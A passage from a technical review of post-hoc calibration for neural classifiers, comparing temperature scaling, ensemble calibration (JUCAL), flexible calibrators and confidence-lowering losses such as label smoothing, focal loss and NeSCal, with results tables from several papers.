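|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 0.703 | 0.534 | 0.482 | 0.788 | 0.776 |
| Dropout | 0.678 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.790 | 0.771 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.686 | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.779 | 0.760 |
| Proposed sampling method | 2.015 | 0.490 | 0.528 | 0.826 | 0.788 |

The proposed method agrees most closely with the annotators at T = 1, but least closely once each method has its own fitted temperature. Inoshita and Ueno conclude that calibration against a single correct label and agreement with the annotators are independent goals, and that a temperature can improve one while worsening the other.

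The fitted temperatures suggest a simpler explanation for the proposed method's early lead, which may have come largely from its sharper initial probabilities. The three baselines were underconfident, and the proposed method was overconfident. Sharpening the baselines brought them closer to the votes, which are often concentrated on a few emotions because only three to five people voted on each comment. Once the baselines were scaled, the proposed method had a higher JSD than any of them, with or without its own scaling.

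The comparison is still imperfect because the study chose each temperature by NLL, not JSD. A temperature below 1 might bring the proposed method's JSD from the annotators below 0.490, and other temperatures might improve the baselines further. Fitting every method's temperature to the annotators' votes on held-out comments would resolve this. The proposed method also ranked doubtful predictions better, and since temperature hardly affects that ranking, this advantage needs another explanation.

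### Before or after averaging

To fit a temperature to an ensemble, one can either average the members' probabilities and then scale the average, or scale each member's logits and then average. *JUCAL*, a 2026 paper on calibrating ensembles, calls these "pool-then-calibrate" and "calibrate-then-pool". They give different results because the softmax is not linear.

Suppose three networks classify two photographs as cat or dog. On the first photograph, all three assign "cat" a probability of 0.533. On the second, they assign it 0.90, 0.35 and 0.35, which also average 0.533.

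| | Average at T = 1 | T = 0.5 after averaging | T = 0.5 before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members agree | 0.533 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| Members disagree | 0.533 | 0.566 | 0.479 |

A temperature applied after averaging acts only on the average, so it treats the two photographs alike. Applying it before averaging makes each member's prediction more confident. This raises the ensemble's confidence where the members agree, but only strengthens the disagreement where they don't. On the second photograph, the two members that predict dog now outweigh the one that predicts cat, so the predicted class changes.

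Temperature scaling is guaranteed not to change accuracy for a single network or when applied after averaging, but not when applied before it. Inoshita and Ueno scaled before averaging and found slight changes in the predicted classes. A paper that scales before averaging should report accuracy again after calibration.

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, argue that neither version is enough. An ensemble can be uncertain because every member finds the input ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the members confidently contradict each other, which suggests that the training data did not settle the question (epistemic uncertainty). The ensemble may overstate one kind and understate the other, in which case raising or lowering a single temperature fixes one error and worsens the other. Their method, also called JUCAL, therefore fits two constants:

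p(x) = (1/M) Σₘ softmax( [(1 − c₂) f̄(x) + c₂ fₘ(x)] / c₁ )

where fₘ(x) is the list of logits from member m, f̄(x) is the mean over the M members, c₁ is a temperature applied to every member, and c₂ moves the members' logits away from their mean (above 1) or toward it (below 1). The user tries a grid of values and keeps the pair with the lowest NLL on held-out data.

For the photograph on which the members agree, c₂ has no effect. For the one on which they disagree, with c₁ = 1, the probability of "cat" is 0.579 at c₂ = 0, 0.533 at c₂ = 1 and 0.487 at c₂ = 1.5. Setting c₂ = 1 reproduces calibrate-then-pool, while c₂ = 0 averages the logits and then scales them, which is close but not identical to pool-then-calibrate.

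Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on fine-tuned language models for six text classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. They built ensembles of 5 and 50 models by repeatedly adding whichever model most improved the validation NLL. On all twelve data sets, the 50-model ensemble with JUCAL had a lower test NLL than any ensemble that was uncalibrated or had one temperature fitted after averaging. On most of them, a 5-model ensemble with JUCAL also beat the 50-model ensemble with one temperature fitted after averaging, and it took about a tenth of the compute to run.

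Part of this improvement may come from scaling before averaging rather than from c₂. In the same experiments, calibrate-then-pool also ranked doubtful cases better and produced smaller sets of candidate classes at a given level of coverage. Pool-then-calibrate rarely improved anything but the NLL. A new ensemble method that uses JUCAL would therefore have an unfair advantage over an older one scaled after averaging. JUCAL is easy to apply to every method because, for a single network, f̄ and fₘ are the same, so c₂ cancels out and leaves ordinary temperature scaling.

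### Is one temperature the right correction?

A single temperature is the simplest correction that every method can share, but it may not be the best. The largest test of the alternatives is the CalArena benchmark, published in May 2026. It contains 1,791 experiments by the paper's table (described as "nearly 2,000"), each consisting of a trained model's predictions on one data set. The benchmark fits every calibrator on the validation predictions and scores it on the test predictions. Only 41 experiments involve images, and the rest use tabular data.

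Berta and colleagues score each calibrator by its Post-Hoc Improvement, a proper score before calibration minus the same score after it. They mainly use the Brier score, because a single confident mistake can make the NLL infinite. Post-Hoc Improvement also falls when a calibrator damages the model's ability to separate cases.

This measure can rank calibrators applied to the same model. It should not be used to rank training methods, because a badly calibrated model has the most to gain from calibration. A comparison of training methods should use the score after calibration.

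For two classes, the most successful calibrators on average were all small extensions of temperature scaling. Platt scaling adds a constant to the scaled logit, quadratic scaling also adds a term for the square of the logit, and beta calibration gives separate weights to ln p and ln(1 − p). How much calibration helped depended on the models. For classical tabular models with two classes, the best calibrator beat about 60% of its competitors, while leaving the model uncalibrated beat about half.

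With more classes, the best method was structured matrix scaling, from Berta and colleagues' earlier paper on flexible corrections. The table gives the average improvement in Brier score, multiplied by 100, for problems with k classes.

| Calibrator | Parameters | Classical tabular | Advanced tabular | Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
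| Vector scaling | 2k | 0.45 | 0.01 | 4.84 | 0.02 |
| Structured vector scaling | 2k, penalized | 0.52 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 0.33 |
| Structured matrix scaling | k² + k, penalized | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 | – |
| Dirichlet calibration | k² + k, penalized | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.06 | – |
| Matrix scaling | k² + k | −0.02 | −0.06 | −10.46 | – |

Matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration can both represent every correction that a single temperature can make, and many others. But Berta and colleagues find that neither improves substantially on temperature scaling, and on the image data their average improvement is far smaller than temperature scaling's, or negative. They attribute this to overfitting, and the p/(2m) approximation shows why. With 10 classes and 5,000 calibration examples, fitting the 110 parameters of matrix scaling raises NLL by about 0.011. With 100 classes and 10,100 parameters, the estimated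 increase is about 1.0. The approximation is no longer reliable with that many parameters, but the increase is clearly larger than the average NLL reduction of 0.54 from a single temperature on the image data.

Structured matrix scaling fits the same matrix but penalizes the diagonal entries, off-diagonal entries and constants separately, with penalties that depend on the number of classes and examples. Dirichlet calibration also has penalties. The benchmark ran every calibrator with fixed settings, so Dirichlet calibration might do better if its penalties were tuned.

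The benchmark left these methods out on ImageNet because a full matrix would need about a million parameters. Ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and a uniform distribution, performed best there. Its average Brier improvement was 0.42, against 0.32 for plain temperature scaling. But plain temperature scaling improved NLL more, by 0.040 against 0.026.

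Choosing a calibrator by ECE alone can favor one that greatly reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, Berta and colleagues also tried histogram calibration, which sorts predictions into bins and replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. The version with equal numbers of predictions in each bin reduced ECE by 2.8 percentage points, almost as much as temperature scaling, but lowered accuracy by 74 points.

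On the smaller image data sets, temperature scaling achieved 79% of the Brier improvement of structured matrix scaling and 94% of its NLL improvement. The remaining gap in NLL averaged 0.037, so a new loss that beats its baseline by 0.02 or 0.03 NLL after temperature scaling might have removed only calibration error that a better calibrator would also remove. Structured matrix scaling also raised accuracy on these data sets by an average of 0.8 percentage points. If it is applied only to the new method, even a gain in accuracy may come from the calibrator.

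### What "the same calibration" should mean

A fair comparison should use the same family of corrections, held-out data and fitting procedure for every model, but fit T separately for each. In the emotion study, the best temperature was 0.69 for the deep ensemble and 2.0 for the proposed method. Applying either value to both would have corrected one model and made the other worse. If each method is trained with five random seeds, T should be fitted separately for each of the five networks.

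A fair comparison fits every method's temperature on the same held-out examples, none of which were used for training. Each fit minimizes the same quantity, normally the NLL, over the same range of temperatures. A fitted T at the edge of that range suggests that the range was too narrow, as appears to have happened in Chidambaram and Ge's experiments. Publishing the fitted temperatures also helps readers see how much of a difference between methods at T = 1 was due to overconfidence or underconfidence.

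A single temperature is a sensible default calibrator. It needs little data, doesn't change a single network's predicted classes, and removes most of the calibration error that better calibrators can remove from image classifiers. If the new method leads only slightly after temperature scaling, researchers should repeat the comparison with a stronger calibrator for every method, such as structured matrix scaling, or structured vector scaling when there are many classes. If the lead then disappears, a better post-hoc correction could have replaced the new method. Researchers should choose the calibrator before seeing the test scores, so that they can't pick whichever one favors the new method.

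## Losses that lower confidence, before and after temperature scaling

Fitting a temperature to every method matters most when the new loss works by lowering the network's confidence, because a temperature above 1 also does that. Label smoothing and focal loss are the best-known losses of this kind. Before temperature scaling, networks trained with them are usually much better calibrated than networks trained with cross-entropy, but fitting a temperature to each network removes most of that advantage and often leaves the cross-entropy network better calibrated.

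### Label smoothing

Cross-entropy normally uses a target of 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes a small share ε of that probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

ỹₖ = (1 − ε) yₖ + ε/K

With 10 classes and ε = 0.05, the target is 0.955 for the true class and 0.005 for each of the others. Putting these targets into the cross-entropy splits the loss in two:

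loss = (1 − ε) · [−ln p(y)] + ε · [−(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ]

where p(y) is the probability of the true class. The first bracket is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is smallest when every class has probability 1/K, and it grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. Label smoothing therefore amounts to cross-entropy plus a reward for spreading out the prediction, even when the prediction is right.

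Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the true class's logit and the others grows, but the smoothed loss is lowest at a finite gap. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) point out in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that this gap is the same for every example. In the case above, it is ln(0.955/0.005) = 5.25.

Label smoothing and a high temperature both keep the gaps small, but a high temperature preserves their relative sizes, while label smoothing pulls them toward a single value. Suppose that ordinary training gives an easy image a gap of 20 and a hard one a gap of 8. A temperature of 2 reduces these to 10 and 4, giving confidences of 0.9996 and 0.858. Label smoothing pulls both gaps toward 5.25 and both confidences toward 0.955.

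### Focal loss

Focal loss comes from object detection, where easy examples can overwhelm the training. It multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes surer of the true class:

loss = −(1 − p(y))ᵞ · ln p(y)

Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. At γ = 3, the factor is 0.125 when the true class has probability 0.5 and 0.001 when it has probability 0.9. Confidence can still rise toward 1 on an example with an unambiguous label, but the gradient shrinks quickly as it does. At p(y) = 0.9, the gradient on the true class's logit is about 260 times smaller than under cross-entropy.

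Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, relate this loss to entropy. For γ of at least 1, (1 − p)ᵞ is never smaller than 1 − γp, so the loss is at least −ln p(y) + γ p(y) ln p(y). The quantity −p(y) ln p(y) is one of the terms that make up the entropy H of the prediction, and none of those terms is negative. It follows that

focal loss ≥ −ln p(y) − γH

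The right-hand side is cross-entropy minus a reward for entropy. Because this is only a bound, describing focal loss as cross-entropy with an entropy reward is less exact than the corresponding description of label smoothing.

Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, connect focal loss with temperature more precisely. With two classes and a true probability of 0.8, the expected focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a prediction of about 0.63 rather than 0.8, so focal loss is not proper. They prove that training with focal loss is equivalent to adding a fixed layer that raises the network's confidence and then training that layer's output with a proper loss. In the example, the layer turns 0.63 into 0.8. Users read the network's probabilities before this imaginary layer, which is why those probabilities are less confident.

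For two classes, the layer is almost exactly a temperature below 1. Its effect always lies between those of two temperatures:

T = 1/(γ + 1) and T = 1/(γ + 1 − ½ ln(γ + 1))

For γ = 2, these are 0.33 and 0.41. The closest single temperature gives probabilities that differ from the layer's by less than 0.1 percentage points. With three or four classes, the layer still raises confidence, but the closest temperature can be off by up to 8 percentage points when γ is large.

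This suggests why networks trained with focal loss often need little further scaling. According to Komisarenko and Kull, a network trained with cross-entropy typically needs a temperature of 2 to 2.5 to undo its overconfidence on new data. For common values of γ, the layer acts like a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5, so leaving it out has about the same effect as applying a temperature of 2 to 2.5, which roughly cancels the overconfidence. This is only a rule of thumb, because γ is chosen before training and need not match the amount of overfitting. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the fitted temperature was 1.59 for cross-entropy, 1.05 for γ = 1, 0.75 for γ = 3 and 0.49 for γ = 7.

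Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, also build in an actual temperature T, which they train together with the network but at a lower learning rate. On three image data sets, this generally matched or beat fitting T afterwards, though most margins were within the variation between runs.

### Cross-entropy against three penalties

The case for label smoothing as a calibration method was already narrow in 2019. Müller and colleagues reported the following values of ECE:

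| Task | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Cross-entropy with fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| ImageNet | 7.1% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| English–German translation | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

"When Does Label Smoothing Help?" shows that label smoothing can calibrate a network without temperature scaling, although temperature scaling calibrated slightly better on all three tasks. In translation, label smoothing produced better translations, but plain cross-entropy had lower NLL at every temperature tested.

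In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) tested what happens when temperature scaling is also applied to the regularized networks. They compared label smoothing, focal loss and an L1 penalty with cross-entropy. The L1 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the logits' absolute values to the loss. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits), and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts sorted by topic. The table gives ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs.

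| Data set | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Before scaling, cross-entropy has the highest ECE on every data set. After scaling, it has the lowest in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is the L1 penalty on 20 Newsgroups, which also has slightly higher accuracy than cross-entropy (73.6% against 72.9%). Some of the other gaps in ECE are too small to mean much, such as 1.35% against 1.37% on CIFAR-100.

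The fitted temperatures were between 1.8 and 4.2 for cross-entropy but mostly close to 1 for the other losses, so scaling barely changed those networks' confidence. On CIFAR-10, the label-smoothed network's temperature was 0.96. Its average confidence was about right, but it was overconfident on its less certain predictions. Like model C in the invented example, it had calibration errors that a single temperature could not fix.

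The ranking by proper scores on CIFAR-10 reverses in the same way. Before scaling, label smoothing had a lower NLL than cross-entropy, 0.366 against 0.468. Scaling left label smoothing's NLL at 0.366 but lowered cross-entropy's to 0.294. It also lowered the Brier score from 0.154 to 0.153 for label smoothing and from 0.158 to 0.141 for cross-entropy.

Focal loss also lowered accuracy, from 90.5% to 87.8% on CIFAR-10, from 64.6% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.9% to 59.2% on 20 Newsgroups. The reversal also occurred with a stronger network than those in the main experiment, which were not very accurate. When Wang and colleagues used a 110-layer ResNet and smaller training batches on CIFAR-10, accuracy with cross-entropy rose to 94.5%. Temperature scaling then reduced ECE from 3.92% to 0.65% with cross-entropy and from 3.32% to 1.50% with label smoothing.

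### How the strength was chosen

Each of the three penalties has a tunable strength: ε for label smoothing, γ for focal loss and a multiplier for the L1 penalty. Wang and colleagues tried five values of each and kept the one with the lowest ECE on the test data. Selecting on test data, normally a fault, favored the regularized losses here because cross-entropy had no strength to tune. This makes cross-entropy's better results after scaling more convincing.

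However, the selection used ECE before scaling, and the best penalty strength before scaling is often not the best after it. In the full results, some weaker penalties did about as well as cross-entropy after scaling, or slightly better. On CIFAR-10, focal loss with γ = 1 had an ECE of 0.84% after scaling, against 0.95% for cross-entropy. On 20 Newsgroups, the weakest L1 penalty had an ECE of 2.47%, against 3.11%. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs.

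The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that gains before scaling are a poor predictor of gains after it, and weaker evidence that penalizing confidence is itself harmful. The clearest damage occurs at penalty strengths high enough to calibrate the network without a temperature, which a researcher comparing methods at T = 1 would choose.

Those strengths do not transfer well between data sets. On SVHN, ε = 0.01 worked best before scaling, while ε = 0.09 gave an ECE of 6.54%, more than twice that of cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, 0.09 was the best of the five values. Wang and colleagues also trained on different amounts of CIFAR-10 data and found that with more data, accuracy rose and the best strength fell. A temperature can be fitted for each of these cases without retraining the classifier.

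### Easy and hard examples

Wang and colleagues explain why a penalty on confidence interferes with later calibration by arguing that it removes information about which examples are hard. Networks tend to learn easy examples first. The penalty therefore holds down confidence on the easy examples while the network is still learning the hard ones, and the two groups end up with similar logits that no temperature can separate again.

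To look for this, they recorded when the network "learned" each training image, meaning the epoch from which it classified the image correctly until the end of training. They then compared the largest logits of images learned early and late. With cross-entropy, these logits covered a wide range and were distributed differently for the early and late images. With label smoothing or the L1 penalty, they fell in a narrow range and differed little between the two groups. In a second experiment, they used the test labels to choose the best temperature at every epoch. With label smoothing, the resulting ECE began to rise partway through training, and it rose earlier and further when the smoothing was stronger.

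Both observations fit the explanation, but the logits came from training images, and similar logits there do not prove that the network cannot rank new images. Müller and colleagues noticed that label-smoothed networks pack training images into tight clusters but spread validation images out more. They did find that label smoothing erased much of another kind of information from a network's output probabilities, namely how similar an image was to the other classes. When they used the output probabilities of one network (the teacher) to train a smaller one (the student) on handwritten digits, a label-smoothed teacher made fewer errors than a teacher trained with dropout (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%).

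### Inverse focal loss

If lowering confidence during training destroys useful information, then raising it might preserve more. Wang and colleagues tested this with an inverse focal loss:

loss = −(1 + p(y))ᵞ · ln p(y)

This gives more weight to examples on which the network is already confident. With γ = 2, the factor is 3.61 at p(y) = 0.9 and 1.21 at p(y) = 0.1, whereas ordinary focal loss has factors of 0.01 and 0.81. (They first tried negative strengths for label smoothing and the L1 penalty, but training often failed.)

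As expected, inverse focal loss made the networks more overconfident, and the fitted temperatures rose with γ. After temperature scaling, inverse focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On SVHN, cross-entropy already did well, and on 20 Newsgroups, ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 did best. Raising γ helped only up to a point. When Wang and colleagues replaced temperature scaling with histogram calibration, inverse focal loss beat cross-entropy only on CIFAR-100, and stronger versions showed no clear trend.

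The CIFAR results under temperature scaling support the lost-information explanation. But if lost information were the only cause, histogram calibration should have shown the same pattern on CIFAR-10, and it did not. The best loss also depended on the data set, so neither raising nor lowering confidence during training is reliably best.

### Later tests

Wang and colleagues' conclusion about these losses has become a common view. *h-calibration* (2025), a paper on post-hoc calibration, lists reports that label smoothing, norm penalties, focal loss and Mixup make networks harder to calibrate after training. The newer evidence supports this better for label smoothing than for focal loss.

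In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) studied how well networks rank correct predictions above wrong ones. Label smoothing made the ranking worse on ImageNet and in pixel-by-pixel labelling of street scenes, and stronger smoothing made it worse still. To keep errors to at most 1% of accepted predictions on ImageNet, a user of any of the label-smoothed networks would have to reject almost every image.

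Xia and colleagues trace this to the gradient of the loss. Compared with cross-entropy, label smoothing adds a downward push on the largest logit of

ε · (1 − P) − ε/K

where P is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. For ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.10 on a prediction that is certainly right and 0.05 on one that has an even chance of being wrong. Label smoothing therefore holds back the network's confidence most where it is most justified. This is close to Wang and colleagues' explanation, but it follows from the formula and does not depend on the order in which the network learns its examples.

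Xia and colleagues recovered much of the lost ranking by subtracting the mean logit, dividing the logits by a measure of their size and using the largest result as the confidence score. This hardly helped networks trained with cross-entropy. Subtracting the mean makes the score depend only on the full list of probabilities, so that list must still contain information that the top probability alone does not. A flexible post-hoc method could in principle use this information, but a single temperature cannot.

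Komisarenko and Kull's focal loss results on CIFAR-100 contradict those of Wang and colleagues. Komisarenko and Kull trained a 50-layer ResNet five times with each loss on three image data sets, including TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table compares cross-entropy with focal loss at γ = 3, after temperature scaling.

| Data set | Loss | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
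| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 0.16 | 1.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal | 94.3% | 0.19 | 1.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.6% | 0.88 | 3.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal | 77.3% | 0.81 | 1.28% |
| TinyImageNet | Cross-entropy | 49.9% | 2.21 | 5.57% |
| TinyImageNet | Focal | 51.6% | 2.04 | 2.21% |

Cross-entropy does better on CIFAR-10, but focal loss has lower NLL and ECE on the other two data sets. Komisarenko and Kull also fitted a two-parameter calibrator that combines a temperature with the confidence-raising layer from their proof. Focal loss kept its lead under this more flexible correction, with an NLL of 2.03 on TinyImageNet, compared with 2.19 for cross-entropy.

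The two papers used different architectures, training lengths and amounts of weight decay. On CIFAR-100, networks trained with cross-entropy needed an average temperature of 2.19 in Wang and colleagues' experiment and 1.31 in Komisarenko and Kull's. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement, but neither paper varies them enough to tell.

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (November 2026), Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque also found a benefit from focal loss that temperature scaling does not explain. They trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters for five rounds on its own answers to trivia questions, then tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions. They measured ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.742 with focal loss and 0.704 with cross-entropy.

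Focal loss looked worse at first because it left the model underconfident. With a temperature fitted before the five rounds and never updated, ECE was 0.147 for focal loss and 0.090 for cross-entropy. Refitting the temperature on labelled data brought these to 0.091 and 0.089, so comparing the losses at the old temperature would have been unfair to focal loss. The model was trained on its own answers, which is unusual, so the gain in ranking may not carry over to ordinary classifiers.

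The broadest test covers 420 image classifiers. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared cross-entropy with label smoothing, focal loss, an explicit entropy reward, and label smoothing combined with that reward. They used eight tasks, from animal photographs to mammograms, and kept the strengths of label smoothing and the entropy reward the same throughout. After post-hoc calibration, none of the special losses was consistently better or worse than cross-entropy. They conclude that such losses are unnecessary when post-hoc calibration is available, although without it the combined loss usually gave the best probabilities on data that differed from the training data.

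## Gains that remain after every method is recalibrated

A loss that does not consistently help across many tasks can still help on some of them. Some papers also report training methods that outperform the baseline even after both are recalibrated in the same way.

If one method still has lower NLL after each method is given its own fitted temperature, the difference must come from lower refinement error, from calibration error that a single temperature cannot correct (as with Chidambaram and Ge's overlapping classes), or from chance. Fitting a more flexible calibrator to both networks may remove the remaining calibration error, but not a difference in refinement. Repeated training runs show how much of the difference could be due to chance.

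### A penalty on disagreement between neighbors

In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, published in October 2026, Idan Horowitz and Avigdor Gal propose NeSCal, which penalizes a network for making different predictions on similar inputs. Training begins with ordinary cross-entropy. At a chosen epoch, NeSCal takes the network's internal representation of each training example (the activations just before the last layer) and links the example to the ten others with the most similar representations. From then on, the loss is

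loss = cross-entropy + λ · [average of JSD(pᵢ, pⱼ) over all linked pairs]

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the predicted probabilities for two linked examples and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. The penalty doesn't use the labels. Its weight λ falls gradually to zero by the end of training.

Horowitz and Gal's analysis suggests why this could fix errors that a temperature cannot. Consider two neighbors with the same predicted class, whose predictions are correct with true probabilities aᵢ and aⱼ. Let eᵢ and eⱼ be the amounts by which the network's confidence exceeds these. Replacing both confidences with their average reduces the expected sum of squared errors exactly when

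(aᵢ − aⱼ)² < E[(eᵢ − eⱼ)²]

where E is an average over training runs. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.80 and 0.76 and the confidences are 0.95 and 0.75. Averaging moves both confidences to 0.85 and cuts the sum of squared errors from 0.0226 to 0.0106. If the confidences were instead 0.95 and 0.91, both would be too high by 0.15, and averaging would raise the sum slightly, from 0.0450 to 0.0458. Averaging therefore helps with errors that differ between neighbors, while a temperature above 1 helps with overconfidence that they share. The analysis is idealized, since the penalty only pulls predictions toward each other.

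### Eight training methods after temperature scaling

Horowitz and Gal compared NeSCal with cross-entropy and six other methods: focal loss, label smoothing, a margin-based version of label smoothing that penalizes only large gaps between logits, and three losses with an explicit calibration penalty (MMCE, MDCA and s-AvUC). They tested five image settings, three tabular settings and three text settings. Within each setting, they used the same data, architecture, optimizer and number of epochs for all methods. They chose every method's hyperparameters by validation NLL, then fitted a temperature to each network on the same validation data. Most results are averages over four random seeds.

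Temperature scaling removed most of the differences in ECE. In the four CIFAR settings, the gap between the best and worst method was 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before scaling and 0.5 to 1.1 points after it. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, label smoothing went from the lowest ECE of the eight methods (1.39%) to the highest (2.52%).

More of the differences in NLL remained. After scaling, NeSCal had the lowest NLL in seven of the eight image and tabular settings. The table shows how much lower its NLL was than those of cross-entropy and the strongest other method. Helena, Jannis and Covertype are tabular data sets with 100, 4 and 7 classes, respectively.

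| Setting | Lead over cross-entropy, before scaling | Lead over cross-entropy, after | Strongest other method, after | Lead over that method | NeSCal's standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.0222 | 0.0165 | Focal loss | 0.0115 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.0220 | 0.0009 | Focal loss | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.0756 | 0.0545 | Focal loss | 0.0508 | 0.019 |
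| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.1025 | 0.0457 | Focal loss | 0.0068 | 0.018 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.0578 | 0.0317 | s-AvUC | −0.0032 | 0.026 |
| Helena | 0.0117 | 0.0121 | Margin-based smoothing | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Jannis | 0.0059 | 0.0073 | MDCA | 0.0062 | 0.001 |
| Covertype | 0.0017 | 0.0029 | s-AvUC | 0.0004 | 0.001 |

Four of NeSCal's seven leads are smaller than the variation between seeds, so "seven of eight" overstates the result. NeSCal clearly beats every other method only in the two ResNet-50 settings on CIFAR, where its NLL is about 6% below the next best, and on Jannis, where it is 0.9% below.

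The first two rows show why the methods should be compared after scaling. Before scaling, NeSCal's lead over cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 was almost the same for both architectures. After scaling, about three quarters of that lead remained with the ResNet-50, but only 4% with the WideResNet.

Where NeSCal's lead survived, it seems to come largely from separating the cases better. On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-50, NeSCal raised accuracy from 75.3% to 77.2%. Horowitz and Gal also estimated a refinement error from the Brier score of the predicted class, and NeSCal's was lower than cross-entropy's in ten of the eleven settings. The exception was CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, where the lead in NLL had disappeared.

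They also applied four more flexible post-hoc calibrators to every method. When each training method was paired with the best of the five calibrators for it, NeSCal still had the lowest NLL in six of the eight image and tabular settings. This was a demanding test because three of the calibrators use the network's internal representation as well as its outputs, so they can also lower refinement error, which no function of the outputs alone can do.

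Two control experiments, both scored before temperature scaling, test whether the links and the schedule matter. On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-50, NLL was 0.878 for cross-entropy and 0.803 for NeSCal. Linking random examples, with the penalty adjusted to the same initial size, raised NeSCal's NLL to 0.879, so the gain depends on linking similar examples. Keeping λ constant gave 0.873, so nearly all of the gain also depends on relaxing the penalty during training.

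The methods received unequal amounts of tuning. On CIFAR-100, NeSCal's search covered 35 combinations of starting epoch and λ, while label smoothing had at most two strengths to choose from and cross-entropy had no extra setting to tune. This difference could explain some of the small leads.

NeSCal did worse on text, where it never had the lowest NLL. On 20 Newsgroups, its NLL after scaling was 0.729, barely below cross-entropy's 0.731. Label smoothing reached 0.636 and its margin-based version 0.632. These two methods also raised accuracy from 76.9% to about 83%, so their gain on this data set is also real. Comparing the methods by ECE would not have shown this gain, because cross-entropy had the lowest ECE of all eight methods after scaling.

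In the other two text settings, which used Amazon reviews, NeSCal trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen language model and improved NLL by less than 1% before scaling. Horowitz and Gal suggest that neighboring reviews share errors that come from the frozen features, and that making their predictions agree cannot correct these errors.

### How much of focal loss's lead is real

Focal loss lowers confidence during training and can also change what the network learns. The same experiments separate these two effects. The table gives test NLL.

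| Setting | Cross-entropy, before | Focal loss, before | Cross-entropy, after | Focal loss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.1972 | 0.1572 | 0.1575 | 0.1568 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.8785 | 0.7681 | 0.8070 | 0.7681 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.8782 | 0.8463 | 0.8489 | 0.8452 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.4704 | 1.4960 | 1.4415 | 1.4950 |
| Covertype | 0.2516 | 0.3647 | 0.2478 | 0.2930 |

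With the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, focal loss leads by 0.0400 before temperature scaling and 0.0007 after it, so fitting a temperature would have given the cross-entropy network almost the entire gain. On CIFAR-100, the lead shrinks from 0.1104 to 0.0389, so about a third of it remains. Focal loss also raised accuracy from 76.8% to 78.5% on CIFAR-100 but hardly changed it on CIFAR-10.

The remaining gain shrinks or reverses in other settings. With the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it is only 0.0037. On Tiny-ImageNet, focal loss is clearly worse than cross-entropy after scaling, although Komisarenko and Kull found the opposite with networks that were much less accurate. On Covertype, focal loss makes the network very underconfident. Scaling removes much of the resulting increase in NLL, but the network is also about one percentage point less accurate.

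### Soft calibration losses, then and now

One of the calibration penalties in that comparison, s-AvUC, comes from Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*. They wanted to train networks directly for low ECE. Ordinary ECE is unsuitable as a loss because its bins have hard edges, so the assignment of predictions to bins gives the optimizer no gradient to follow. They therefore let each prediction belong partly to every bin. A prediction with confidence c belongs to bin m, which has its center at ξₘ, with weight

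uₘ(c) = exp(−(c − ξₘ)²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−(c − ξⱼ)²/τ)

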